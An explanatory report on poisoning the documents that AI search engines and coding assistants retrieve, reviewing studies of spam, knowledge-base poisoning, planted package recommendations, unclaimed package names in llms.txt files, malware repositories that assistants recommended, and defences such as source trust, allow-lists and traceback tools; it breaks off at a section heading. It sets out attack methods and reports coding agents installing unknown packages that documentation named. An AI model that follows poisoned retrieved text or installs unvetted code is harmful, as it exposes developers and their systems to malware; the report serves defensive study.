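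Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, tested whether spam that works on Google's ordinary results also works on search engines that use a language model to write answers. They ran 11,800 search terms through Google, kept the top 50 results for each, and used detectors based on earlier research to find pages using classic spam techniques. They selected 1,000 of these pages, 200 for each of five techniques, including keyword stuffing, cloaking and link farms. They gave each page's query to nine AI search systems, three times each, and counted the spam as successful if the answer linked to the page.

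On average, the systems stopped 15.7% of attempts by deciding not to search. Of the remaining attempts, 98.2% failed because the spam page wasn't among the retrieved results. Of those that got through retrieval, 85.2% failed because the model left the page out of its answer. About 0.22% of all attempts survived all three steps (0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148). Keyword stuffing never succeeded. The most successful technique mixed copied legitimate text with advertising for illegal goods.

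That figure partly reflects how Chen and colleagues chose the pages. They picked spam that had succeeded on Google and had presumably been written for it. Another search backend might rank such a page low, or not have it in its index, without recognising it as spam. ChatNoir similarly returned few spam sites without any special defences. ChatGPT let nothing through, but it did not search for 75.8% of the queries. The researchers used models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, which were well out of date by 2026. Luo, Peng and colleagues found in *Unsafe LLM-Based Search* that AI search engines do quote malicious content and cite malicious sites.

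Chen and colleagues then tried to manipulate the AI systems themselves. They put up 450 websites and tested seven ways of preparing pages to appeal to the systems. They controlled only these sites and couldn't see the systems' intermediate steps. Two of the methods doubled the rate of successful manipulation compared with a baseline. The researchers reported the problems to the main vendors.

Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, cite this result as evidence that manipulation aimed at the answering model works where search engines already filter out classic spam. They studied pages that an attacker had rewritten to make AI search engines more likely to cite them. When site owners do this to promote their own pages, it is called generative engine optimisation (GEO). The rewritten pages contained no false statements or hidden instructions. Across five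 models and seven rewriting methods, the attacks succeeded 50.32% of the time without a defence. A filter that removed text with unusual perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model) did about as well as no defence.

Li and colleagues' experiment began with the rewritten page already among the ten candidates for the answer, whereas the systems in Chen and colleagues' experiment stopped most classic spam before that point. Getting a page retrieved is easier in a documentation index that accepts submissions from anyone, because the page competes with a handful of others on the same library instead of with the whole web.

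Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, ran 13 models as search agents on 308 cases each, with manipulated web pages among the evidence. The models differed in which attacks they were vulnerable to, so results for one model may not hold for another.

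## What have poisoned pages made code assistants do?

In laboratory tests, poisoned pages have made models write code with security flaws and import packages that an attacker chose. Outside the laboratory, coding agents have installed unknown software because a company's documentation named it, and chatbots have recommended repositories that spread malware. Researchers set up most of these cases, and there is much less evidence of real victims.

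Three experiments measured how much an attacker can change generated code by adding material to the collection a model retrieves from. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) added vulnerable functions from real software projects. Ye and colleagues, who staged the matplotlib_safe attack, added documentation that recommends the attacker's package. Gadey and colleagues added code samples with a flaw the attacker had picked in advance.

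| | Vulnerable functions | Documentation naming a package | Samples with a chosen flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker knew | The developer's request, or nothing about it | Typical requests, but not the developer's exact one | The task, but not the developer's wording |
| What the attacker added | One function per request, or functions equal to 20% of the collection | Pages making up as little as 0.01% of the collection | 85 samples, one per task, beside 12,053 clean entries |
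| Languages | C, C++, Java and Python | Python, Rust and JavaScript | Java and C |
| Models | Four, including CodeLlama | Several, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 | Three, including CodeLlama |
| Result | With CodeLlama, about 48% of the code was vulnerable if the attacker knew the request, and about 36% if not | Over 50% success for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn | 80% to 93% success, depending on the model |

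### Vulnerable functions from real projects

Lin and colleagues took 12,053 functions from ReposVul, a dataset of vulnerabilities from real projects that contains a flawed and a repaired version of each function. The repaired versions made up the clean collection, and the attacker could add flawed ones. For example, a flawed function might call gets, which reads input in C without checking its length. If the model retrieves the flawed function, it may call gets in its own code.

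In one scenario, the attacker could predict a developer's request, perhaps from public project requirements or code-review discussions, and added a flawed function for the same purpose. In the other, the attacker knew nothing about the requests and added flawed versions of many common functions. The second attacker needed far more material to do less damage. A fifth of the collection is about 2,400 functions, and an index operator is much more likely to notice 2,400 suspicious additions than one.

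The percentages need care, because they count every vulnerable output. In the notation used for retrieval, where E is the retrieved text that reaches the prompt, the measure is

rate = (1/|Q|) × Σ I[LLM(q, E) is vulnerable].

The sum runs over all requests q in the set Q, and I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. If 100 requests produce 48 vulnerable functions, the rate is 48%, even if the model would have written 30 of them without a poisoned example and the attack added only 18 percentage points. Models often write insecure code without being attacked. Gadey and colleagues cite a study in which 62% of C programs generated without retrieved examples were vulnerable.

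In the same experiment, giving the models three examples instead of one improved their code but produced 6.5% more vulnerabilities with one of the two retrievers. A developer who tunes a system only for working code would tend to choose the riskier setting.

The requests may have made retrieval easier than it is in practice. Many functions had no comment describing what they did, so Lin and colleagues had a language model write the request from the repaired code. Such a request probably matches the stored functions more closely than a developer's question would.

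### Documentation that recommends a package

Only Ye and colleagues tested poisoned documentation, the case closest to web spam. Their result is also easier to attribute to the attack, because models rarely suggest obscure packages on their own and would almost never suggest one the attacker had just invented. When the researchers asked two models 100 times each to complete a line of Python that imports a machine-learning package, DeepSeek-V3 chose scikit-learn every time and GPT-4o chose it 98 times.

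Code assistants' habit of recommending a few famous packages once protected developers. Public repositories such as PyPI have long contained malicious packages, but most did little harm because few people came across them. Poisoned documentation can lead an assistant to recommend such a package to anyone who asks about the library it imitates.

Ye and colleagues tested the attack on systems built with LlamaIndex and LangGraph, two widely used retrieval frameworks. It worked with invented package names and with real malicious packages, including one named with a misspelling of Requests, a popular Python library. The models often recommended the package without warning or explanation.

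The 50% success rate is a separate finding from the result at 0.01% of the collection, where the paper reports that the attack can still succeed but not that it succeeds half the time.

An attacker could plant the documentation and see whether it works before registering the package name. An index operator who checked the page on the day it arrived might find an unregistered package name, which looks like an ordinary mistake.

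### A flaw chosen in advance

An attacker who relies on existing vulnerable code is limited to the flaws it already contains. Gadey and colleagues give the example of path traversal, a flaw that lets an outsider reach files outside the intended folder. If a developer wants a page for downloading log files, a known path traversal flaw in a program that unpacks archives may be a poor match. The retriever may rank the existing code too low, or the model may not copy the flawed part.

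Their attacker therefore chose both the task and the flaw. An attempt counted as a success only if the system retrieved the sample and the generated code contained the chosen flaw. Other flaws the model introduced didn't count, so this test is stricter than the one Lin and colleagues used. The 85 samples covered ten classes of flaw, mostly from a list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. All 85 samples appeared in the top three results, and the success rates correspond to between 68 and 79 of them changing the code as intended.

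Together the samples made up 0.7% of the collection, but the attack needed a much smaller proportion for any one request. The attacker prepared one sample for each task, so a developer's request matched one poisoned entry among about 12,000, which is close to the lowest proportion Ye and colleagues tested. A collection that is more than 99.9% clean can therefore still produce a bad answer to a particular question.

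Gadey and colleagues also gave their attacker no access to the retriever, the model or the collection, and the attacker could not try a query while preparing the samples. A web spammer, by contrast, can check a page's Google ranking every day and adjust the page until it ranks well. Keeping the retriever's workings secret, as Google does with its spam signals, would not have stopped Gadey and colleagues' attack.

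However, every test request was for a task the attacker had anticipated. Requests for other tasks would not have retrieved a matching sample, so the success rates do not measure the share of all requests that an attack of this size would affect.

### What the experiments assume

The experiments start after the poisoned material has entered the collection and stop once the model has written the code. The full chain of events has two more links:

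P(harm) = P(indexed) × P(retrieved) × P(model complies) × P(code runs).

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The experiments measure the middle two and in effect set the others to 1. For example, if one poisoned page in five gets into an index, the attack then works 80% of the time, and a quarter of developers run the result without noticing anything wrong, the chance of harm is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25, or 4%. The first and last numbers are invented, since none of the experiments estimates them.

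Gadey and colleagues assume that nobody checks every retrieved sample before it goes into the prompt, which is realistic for automated systems. But an operator who checks submissions to the index, as Context7 does, would lower the first probability. Ye and colleagues make stronger assumptions. They assume the developer doesn't know the official package name, doesn't read the retrieved pages, and runs the new package without checking it. They point out that chat interfaces usually don't show detailed sources by default. A developer who has used matplotlib for years would be harder to fool than a beginner.

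The last step also depends on the kind of attack. A malicious package can do damage as soon as someone installs or runs it, but a security flaw does no harm until the developer deploys the program and someone exploits it. That leaves time for a code review or security scanner to catch the flaw.

The published success rates also come from older models. Meta released CodeLlama in 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By late 2026 developers were using much stronger models. A stronger model might notice the flaw in a sample, or recognise that matplotlib_safe isn't the usual plotting library. But it might also follow retrieved documentation more faithfully, which is what developers want when a library is newer than the model's training data. The published rates don't show which effect is larger. Investigations in 2026 involved current commercial assistants,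 but they recorded what some of them did, not how often they did it.

### Documentation that names unclaimed packages

One of these investigations showed that the last step may not require a developer. It used llms.txt files, the guides that websites publish for language models. The documentation came from the companies themselves, and nobody had planted anything in it.

According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, published in August 2026, researchers searched 6,214 corporate domains, including those of large technology companies, defence contractors and members of the Fortune 500. They found 8,265 llms.txt files and longer companion files. On 120 of the sites, or about one in 50, one of these files pointed to packages or domains with no owner.

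Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, identifies the researcher as Alon Hertz and reports 227 affected installation commands. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* names the security firm Pandex and gives slightly different totals of 8,565 files and 237 references. The difference may be an error in one of the accounts, and it doesn't change the finding.

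The names were unclaimed because companies had renamed or abandoned a package, let a domain expire, or made a typing error. AI tools may also have invented some of the names while drafting documentation. The problem affected six package repositories, including PyPI and npm, the main repository for JavaScript.

The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded harmless packages that sent them a message when installed. Tom's Hardware reported that the first message arrived after four minutes. Within an hour, one came from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed. The packages also recorded which program started the installation, and the records pointed to Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research. These records matter because a count of installations alone could have included security companies' machines, which automatically install new packages to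 inspect them.

A few dozen messages show that agents in large companies do install packages this way, but they don't give a rate to compare with the laboratory results, because the number of agents that read the commands is unknown. Some may have refused to run them or asked a person first. It is also unknown whether somebody clicked "approve" on each installation.

Heaton argues that mistakes like these were mostly harmless when people read the documentation. A developer who typed the command got an error and looked for the right package. An agent runs the same command, and if a stranger has claimed the name in the meantime, it runs the stranger's code. Heaton quotes Hertz, who blames misplaced trust: "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them."

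Spammers who buy expired domains exploit a similar gap. In both cases the attacker takes over something that a reputable page already recommends, so they don't need to get their own page ranked. The reputable page needn't change, so a filter that compared its current text with last month's would find no difference.

The llms.txt study's demonstrations described so far used harmless packages. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers also found one case in which someone had already used the trick with real malware. That is evidence of a real attacker, but finding a malicious package does not by itself show that an agent installed it.

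A larger survey also found deliberate abuse of the format. Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes copies of much of the web, examined 584,107 llms.txt files from July 2026. Its *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) reports that a few contained prompt injections. Its *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports that 1.20% of the files (about 7,000) contained words from a spam list, and that 2.54% (about 14,800) came from parked domains (registered domains with no real site) advertising themselves to agents.

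These shares are small compared with the 7% to 18% that researchers found in early samples of the web, but the counts aren't equivalent. A word list misses spam that avoids the listed words and can flag an honest site that sells medicines. A plugin generates two thirds of the files, so many of them probably exist because a site owner installed the plugin, not to influence a code assistant.

### Malware behind faked popularity

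Attackers can also publish their own repository and make it look popular. GitHub users can star a repository, and developers often read the number of stars as a sign of quality. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (2024) describes a market in fake stars, which make a repository look more popular much as a link farm does for a web page. A Google search for "buy GitHub stars" turned up a dozen sellers. The paper reports that buyers have used fake stars to promote young companies, pad résumés and spread malware.

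In July 2026 the security firm Island described FakeGit, a malware operation on GitHub. Its *AgentBaiting* (2026) counts about 7,600 malicious repositories. More than 800 of them posed as tools for AI assistants, either skills (sets of instructions that teach an agent a task) or MCP servers (programs that connect an assistant to outside services). These appeared more than 600 times in public catalogues of AI tools, in a wave that peaked in April 2026. The malware was SmartLoader, which installs other malicious programs.

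This was a real attack, with more than 14 million measured downloads across the operation, but the harm is harder to count. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* notes that not every download led to an infection. The total also covers all 7,600 repositories, only about one in ten of which posed as skills and MCP servers, so it doesn't show how many machines the attackers infected with an AI assistant's help.

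In separate tests by Island's researchers, Claude Code, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT all suggested repositories from the campaign. An agent looking for a new tool could find one of these repositories by itself, mistake the attacker's description for genuine documentation, and pass its installation instructions to the user. The tests used current products and real malicious repositories, but the researchers asked the questions. The results show that assistants could have sent developers to the malware. People did download it, but the downloads don't show how they found it.

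*Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* (Neely, 2026) summarises a second Island investigation, published on 13 October 2026, which looked more closely at faked reputation. Attackers had set up 88 repositories with fabricated stars, forks (other users' copies of a project) and change histories. The software in them worked, but the chain of npm packages it depended on delivered a trojan that gives an attacker remote control of a computer.

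One of the repositories was an unofficial tool for connecting to the online-shop platform Shopify. Island's researchers asked ChatGPT for the best tools of that kind, using a new session without logging in so that earlier conversations couldn't influence the answer. ChatGPT put the malicious repository among its top recommendations, and Google's AI Overview also showed it.

Island could not determine what led the assistants to recommend the repository. The stars may have helped, or the assistants may have found a page whose description matched the question. It was also unclear whether the attackers had meant to influence AI systems, since faked popularity also misleads people. A test of one repository can't show how often assistants recommend malicious code, and Neely reports no victim who reached the malware through a chatbot. But a developer who followed ChatGPT's advice would probably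 have had a working Shopify tool and little reason to suspect that it came with malware.

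## Can a documentation index screen pages by their source?

The malicious Shopify tool that ChatGPT recommended to Island's researchers worked, so a reviewer who read only its description would have found little wrong with it. Its publisher was a better clue that it was malicious. Search engines use information about who links to a page, how old its site is and whether the site has broken the rules before. A documentation index can collect some of this information, but an attacker can easily fake much of it.

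### What a good reputation costs

| Signal | Does a documentation index have it? | What it costs to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound links | Often for websites, seldom for code repositories | The price of domains to link from, or of an expired domain that already has links |
| Age | Yes, as the age of the account or organisation | Waiting, or buying an existing account |
| Popularity | Yes, as stars, followers and requests to the index | $0.10 to $2.00 per star |
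| Ownership | Yes, if the index asks owners to prove control | Nothing for the attacker's own repository, but taking over someone else's is hard |
| Past violations | Only if the operator keeps records or uses public ones | A new account |

Popularity is the easiest signal to buy. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* lists seven sellers found through Google in July 2024, some of which promised delivery within hours. At their prices, 250 stars would cost between $25 and $500. Once an owner has claimed a repository, 250 stars are enough for Context7 to verify it, and verified libraries rank higher in its results. A website can qualify with links from more than 200 domains, which cost more to fake if the attacker has to register the domains.

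An index could discount bought stars, as Google now discounts bought links. StarScout, the fake-stars paper's detector, looks for accounts that star one repository and then become inactive, and for groups of accounts that star the same repositories at about the same time. It flags a group of at least 50 accounts and ten repositories if each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. StarScout found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of the repositories it had linked to fake-star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample, so it probably flags few legitimate projects.

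The researchers nevertheless think that, without private data such as IP addresses, this evidence is too weak to justify taking down a repository. Fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal, so a few fake stars don't show that a project's owner bought them.

A repository's age is harder to fake quickly than its stars. About 84% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns had less than ten days of activity, so making new sources wait a month would stop many of them. It would not stop attackers who wait longer. One repository in the study looked like a machine-learning project until a malware link appeared in it six months after its creation.

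To claim a library on Context7, a person adds a file containing a key to the repository, and Context7 checks that the key matches. This shows that the claimant controls the repository, but not that the repository belongs to the project it describes. Someone who uploaded a copy of another project's manual to their own repository could pass this check.

Past violations are useful evidence only if the violator keeps the same name. An operator can record which accounts it has removed and add to that record from public databases. For example, GCVE's *Malicious code in @upstashed/context7-mcp (npm)* (2026) lists a package whose publisher name adds two letters to Upstash, the name of the company behind Context7. An index could check the package names on its pages against such lists, but a package is listed only after somebody has found the malware.

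### Why embedding retrieval ignores links

Embedding retrieval compares the text of a query with the text of each chunk, and incoming links are part of neither. If v(x) is the vector that the embedding model produces from text x, the usual score is

s(q, c) = v(q) · v(c) / (|v(q)| × |v(c)|).

The retrieval score does not depend on which site the chunk c came from or who links to that site. Two identical chunks get the same score, even if one comes from a library's maintainers and the other from a copy uploaded yesterday. Web search engines calculate a page's importance separately and combine it with relevance. Because standard retrieval leaves out that step, unreliable sources can dominate the results, as Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*.

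Judging the content more carefully doesn't necessarily help. Upstash's *Inside Context7's Quality Stack* (2025) describes the copied Next.js documentation that Context7 now labels "Low". The copy had 9,375 code snippets and the official version 9,372. Both scored 82.2 on a benchmark in which language models grade how well a source answers common questions. The publisher was the only useful difference, so Upstash began scoring the organisation behind each source and marking down clones.

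An index can put the source back into the ranking with a formula such as

total = (1 − λ) × s(q, c) + λ × T,

where T is the source's trust score, from 0 to 1, and λ is the weight it gets. Suppose λ is 0.2, an official page scores 0.78 for relevance and 0.9 for trust, and a poisoned copy scores 0.82 and 0.2. The official page wins by 0.80 to 0.70. But if a new library's only manual scores 0.80 for relevance and 0.1 for trust, it gets 0.66 and loses to a less relevant page from a famous site, with scores of 0.70 and 0.9, which gets 0.74. Adding trust to the ranking helps established publishers whether or not their page is the right one.

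Context7 applies reputation earlier, when the assistant's model picks a library from a list. The label is only advice, and a library labelled "Low" stays on the list.

### Hosts that anyone can publish on

A trust score also depends on what counts as a source. Hwang and colleagues count anything from one social media account to a large news site. The choice matters most on hosts where anyone can publish. GitHub and question sites such as Stack Overflow attract many links because much of what they host is useful. If an index scores the whole domain, a page that an attacker posted this morning gets the trust earned by other people's pages. Google's site reputation policy is meant to stop companies from exploiting the same weakness on newspaper sites.

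On GitHub, Upstash can score the organisation because its name is part of the repository's address. Question-and-answer sites are harder to score, since one page can contain answers from several people and a chunk of it may not record who wrote which. Even if the index records the author, it may have only two or three earlier answers to judge them by. Scoring organisations or authors instead of whole sites stops strangers from sharing a reputation, but leaves less evidence about each one.

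Scoring the owner also gives a new repository the reputation of the old ones. Context7's score, for example, counts stars across all of an organisation's repositories. This helps an established company document a new product, but it also helps anyone who breaks into the company's account. An attacker may not need the account, because many projects accept documentation changes from outside contributors. If a maintainer approves a poisoned paragraph without noticing, it carries the project's full reputation.

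### Defences that weigh sources

Hwang and colleagues built a system, RA-RAG, that estimates each source's reliability without human fact-checkers. It gives all sources equal weight at first and asks a set of test questions, which a language model answers separately from each source's documents. For each question, the answer with the most weight behind it counts as correct. A source's reliability is then

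(its answers that match the winning answer) / (questions it answered).

RA-RAG gives more weight to sources that match more often and repeats the calculation until the weights settle. When a user asks a question, it checks sources from most to least reliable, stops once it has found four with relevant material, and takes a weighted vote among them.

In one of the paper's examples, the question was when the eighth season of a television series would return. Two sources gave November 2018 and one gave November 2017, the correct date. A simple majority would have chosen 2018, but RA-RAG had estimated the reliability of the first two sources at 0.26 and 0.32 and the third at 0.89, so the third outweighed them.

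The researchers also simulated nine sources, some of which gave false information 90% of the time. Simple majority voting got much worse once more than four sources were bad, while RA-RAG held up well. With 1,000 sources, consulting only four cut the text processed per question by 99.1% and lowered accuracy only from 78.0% to 76.8%. In a test on real statements, RA-RAG estimated the reliability of two politicians at 17.5% and 53.9%, compared with professional fact-checkers' 16.5% and 60.6%.

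This method suits news better than software. Many outlets report the same event, but a small library may have only one manual and nothing to compare it with. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that specialised topics are difficult for this reason. Agreement between sources is also weak evidence if one person controls several of them, because that person can make them support one another, as the pages of a link farm do. And because RA-RAG calculates reliability in advance, a hacked account would keep its old reliability score until the next update.

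Source trust can also determine how much evidence a filter needs before it blocks a page. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, use a filter that estimates the probability p that a document is malicious and blocks the document if

p ≥ 1/(1 + ρκ).

ρ is how many times worse it is to let a bad document through than to block a good one, and κ is the level of suspicion attached to the source. If ρ is 10 and κ is 1, the filter blocks any document with at least a 9.1% probability of being bad. For the most trusted sources, κ falls to 0.25, which raises the threshold to 28.6%. For the least trusted, it rises to 20, which lowers the threshold to 0.5%.

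In one test, adding source trust lowered the filter's miss rate from 11.8% to 8.6%, with slightly fewer false alarms. But Kumar and Sahaym don't count this as evidence that the method detects poison, because they assigned the sources themselves in a way that let the source alone reveal which documents were poisoned (an AUROC of 1). A real attacker would try to publish under a name that also has honest pages. The method also assumes that an outside identity service stops one person from opening many accounts.

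Their survey of published defences lists others that use information about sources. Some rerank retrieved pages by source, some calculate reliability in advance, and some rely on provenance attestation, in which a publisher cryptographically signs a record of where a document came from. None of the surveyed defences has a defined feedback channel for continually updating how much each source is trusted. Google's manual actions provide a similar kind of feedback, because a reviewer's finding against a site changes how the site ranks.

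Attestation lets an index verify that a manual came from the holder of a particular signing key and that nobody has altered it since. A copied manual with one changed package name would fail the check if the index knew which key the maintainers use. But a signature doesn't show that the contents are safe. The companies whose llms.txt files named unclaimed packages could have signed those files correctly, and an assistant would still have installed whatever a stranger registered under those names. Kumar and Sahaym say their filter can't handle well-written falsehoods with legitimate provenance.

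### Allow-lists of official documentation

An allow-list is the strictest way to screen by source, since it lets the assistant read documentation only from approved publishers. According to Shannon, teams that use Context7 can limit their assistants to verified libraries, and developers can choose individual libraries. An allow-list blocks an attacker who opens a new account and uploads a manual. It doesn't help if an approved publisher makes a mistake or gets hacked, because the list approves publishers rather than individual pages.

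Such lists leave out useful sources. Hwang and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of the resulting loss of accuracy. They compared choosing the four most reliable sources that had relevant documents with choosing the four most reliable sources regardless of relevance. Ignoring relevance lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 58.8% with five sources to choose from, and from 76.8% to 68.9% with 1,000. A fixed list of trusted publishers has the same problem, since the best publishers don't cover every subject. The experiments used general-knowledge questions, and the loss could be larger for obscure libraries.

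Allow-lists also delay new material. A library released last week has few stars or links, so it wouldn't pass an automatic threshold. The model also knows least about libraries this new, because they appeared after its training data ended. The library's developers would have to apply for approval, and until they got it, an assistant restricted to the list would have to guess how the library works.

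The list also needs maintenance. Projects change owners and domains expire, so an approved address may later belong to someone else. Context7 checks daily for libraries that newly qualify for verification, but a library that stops meeting the criteria stays verified unless Context7 revokes its status. Context7 says revocation is rare and lists abandonment, much worse documentation and violations of its terms as possible reasons.

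Companies with stricter requirements can keep their own documentation separate. Upstash sells an edition of Context7 that runs inside a customer's network and combines private sources with the public catalogue. It also sells content scanning and moderation, because these customers hesitate to trust outside documentation even when it comes from public open-source projects.

### How operators vet and remove sources

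Context7's *Prompt Injection and Malware Pattern Detection* describes a classifier that checks each chunk from a public source before indexing and keeps out anything it flags. According to Shannon, the check has two stages so that it wrongly rejects fewer honest submissions. Context7 does not publish a miss rate or a false-positive rate. The classifier looks for prompt injection and signs of malware, so a plain sentence that recommends the wrong package might not trigger it.

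Users can also report libraries with missing or fraudulent content. Each report becomes a public GitHub issue, and Upstash wrote in December 2025 that its staff reviewed these almost daily and had updated or disabled hundreds of repositories as a result. Human review can therefore work at the scale of a documentation index, which is far smaller than the web. However, the total includes repositories with incomplete documentation, so it can't be used to determine how many malicious sources the reports exposed.

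In February 2026 the security firm Noma Labs reported a flaw in Context7 that it called ContextCrush. According to BeyondMachines' *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*, the researchers found that automated requests and page views could inflate Context7's reputation signals and make a malicious library look popular. The more serious problem was a feature that delivered a library's custom instructions to assistants without sanitizing them. *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, states that this could make an agent leak credentials and delete files during an ordinary documentation request.

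Upstash deployed a fix on 23 February, five days after the report. BeyondMachines describes changes to the instructions but mentions none to the popularity signals. Context7 still counts usage towards verification, and its 100 most requested libraries qualify automatically.

The flaw also shows the risk of many assistants sharing one index. The server that connects assistants to Context7 had more than 8 million npm downloads when the flaw became public, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. A poisoned source there could reach users of several companies' products, though removing it once would also protect all of them.

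Assistant makers have published less about how they judge documentation. Anthropic describes a safety check on each domain before Claude Code fetches a page, and OpenAI describes the search index it maintains for Codex. These measures concern whether an address is dangerous and whether its contents come from the live web. Neither company's description covers how a documentation site earns trust or how its owner could contest a block.

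### Who would notice a bad page?

A manual penalty depends on somebody noticing the page, but developers usually see only the code the assistant writes from it, and they have little reason to complain if that code runs.

People miss manipulation even when they read an AI system's answer carefully. *DiscourseFlip* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how poisoned pages can shift the opinions AI systems express. In its user study, 51% of participants moved towards the attacker's position, but over 85% either saw no manipulation or misidentified its target. Developers can test code, unlike opinions, but ordinary tests check whether a program does its job, and a program with a security flaw usually passes them.

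Once someone does suspect an answer, software can help find the page responsible. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system called RAGForensics that starts from a user's question and the wrong answer the user reported. It works as follows:

1. It retrieves the five texts that best match the question.
2. It asks a language model, for each text, whether the text pushes towards the reported answer.
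3. It removes the texts that do and retrieves again.
4. It stops when five texts have passed.

Zhang and colleagues tested RAGForensics against three attacks on three collections of questions and answers, with 50 reported errors for each combination. It found at least 96.8% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 2.7% of the clean ones. Its miss rate stayed below 5% against two more attacks, which the researchers designed for an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Asking the model which texts it had used missed between 17% and 33% of the texts planted to support a false answer, so an assistant's own account of its sources is unreliable.

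Starting from a complaint also greatly reduces false alarms. In the invented 10,000-page index, the filter had a 2% false-positive rate and flagged 198 clean pages. RAGForensics examines only a handful of texts per report, so at the same rate it would wrongly flag about one clean text for every ten reports, which a human reviewer could easily check.

*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes a similar tool that scores each text by how highly it ranked, how closely it matches the question and how much it influences the answer. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to identify the responsible characters within a text. An operator could then remove one bad line from a 50-page manual and keep the rest.

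These tools start working only after someone reports a suspect answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) criticises RAGForensics for this and proposes TRACE, which searches the retrieved documents for words that steer the model towards a particular answer, so it doesn't need to know the wrong answer in advance. In the paper's comparison, TRACE detected poison better than RAGForensics and took less time per question. A tool like this could flag poisoning that developers don't report.

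Code assistants would be harder to investigate than the systems in these experiments. RAGForensics assumes that one company owns the collection, can query the retriever and the model, and receives the complaints. With a service like Context7, one company owns the index and another usually owns the model. Shannon writes that Context7 doesn't take in users' code or conversation history. This protects privacy, but it also prevents the company that runs the index from seeing what its documentation led a model to write. A developer would have to send that company both the question and the bad code. Zhang and colleagues also tested factual questions with short answers, and a wrong date is easier to spot than an insecure function.

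False complaints are another risk. RAGForensics has a model judge whether a text supports the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. If someone complained about a correct answer, the system would flag the honest pages that support it. A person therefore has to confirm that the answer was wrong before anyone removes a page, just as Google's reviewers have to find a violation before they act on a spam report.

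### Quarantine, deterrence and disposable accounts

Package registries already use human review against malicious uploads. When someone reports a project on PyPI, an administrator can quarantine it, which stops people from installing it and its owner from changing it during the investigation. PyPI began using quarantine in August 2024 and had quarantined about 140 projects by the end of that year. It released one and removed the rest.

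For a poisoned page that recommends a malicious package, the registry may be the best place to act. Removing the package protects everyone who follows the page, including assistants that fetched it directly without using an index. The page stays online, however, so if the registry released the package's name, a second attacker could claim it and exploit the same instructions. npm usually prevents this by putting a harmless placeholder under the name. Removal can't help with a page that teaches insecure code, because there is no package to remove.

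An index operator can remove that page, but the removal may not deter its author. A company has reason to check what it publishes because it loses users when it is removed from an index, but an attacker with a disposable account loses only the account. The fake-stars study found that most campaign repositories were active for under ten days, so a penalty that took several weeks would often come after the attacker had moved on. About 57% of the accounts in fake-star campaigns had disappeared, compared with 90% of the repositories, which left many accounts available for the next campaign.

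Removal still reduces harm, because it limits how long a page can affect developers. Suppose an operator takes d days to remove a poisoned page and the attacker needs r days to get a replacement retrieved. The attacker then has a page in the results for

d/(d + r)

of the time. If removal takes 30 days and replacement takes 3, that is 91%. Faster review that cuts removal to 3 days lowers it to 50%. If new sources also have to wait 30 days before they can rank, it falls to 9%. Penalties and source scores therefore work better together, since a removal costs the attacker more when a new account starts with nothing.

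These figures are invented. An attacker who prepares several accounts in advance could avoid much of the wait, as the counterfeit shops did with spare domains. But the spare accounts would all have to look genuine for a month, and an operator who found one could search for others with the same text or pattern of stars.

### What notice and appeal would require

Google can notify a site's owner because owners register their sites with Search Console. Documentation indexes often have no registered owner to notify. Anyone can submit a repository to Context7, so the repository's maintainers may not know it is indexed. Claiming a library gives its owner a dashboard and lets Context7 contact them, but maintainers who haven't heard of the index won't do this. An index operator could open an issue on the project's repository, although this would also alert an attacker who controls the repository.

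A useful notice would identify the passage, what it made an assistant do and how to fix it. Tools that trace an answer to a passage could provide this information if the operator recorded which chunks it sent for each question. The operator would have to keep these records until the appeal ended, but they may reveal what customers were building, which gives it a reason to delete them quickly.

An owner whose application for Context7 verification fails can ask for a manual review through GitHub. Context7's page on screening describes how it blocks and monitors content, but mentions no notice to the person who submitted it and no appeal. Reports of fraudulent libraries become public issues, so the owner can see the accusation, but so can everyone else before a reviewer has decided whether it is true. Context7 asks people to report security vulnerabilities privately, and it could also keep reports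 that accuse a named project of spreading malware private until someone has checked them.

The appeal should go to someone other than the original reviewer, which Google's ordinary process doesn't guarantee. It also has to be quick, because while a small library's only manual is missing, assistants will guess from old training data or retrieve someone else's copy, which may be less safe than the page under review.

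## Can content filters catch poisoned pages written to pass them?

Source checks don't help with a poisoned page from a publisher with a clean record, so an index operator has to examine the page's text. Researchers have built many filters for this, and some remove more than 90% of poisoned text in their developers' tests. The filters do much worse on pages without the superficial traces that researchers' methods leave in test data. Most of the tests also used general-knowledge questions instead of software manuals.

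### Four warning signs

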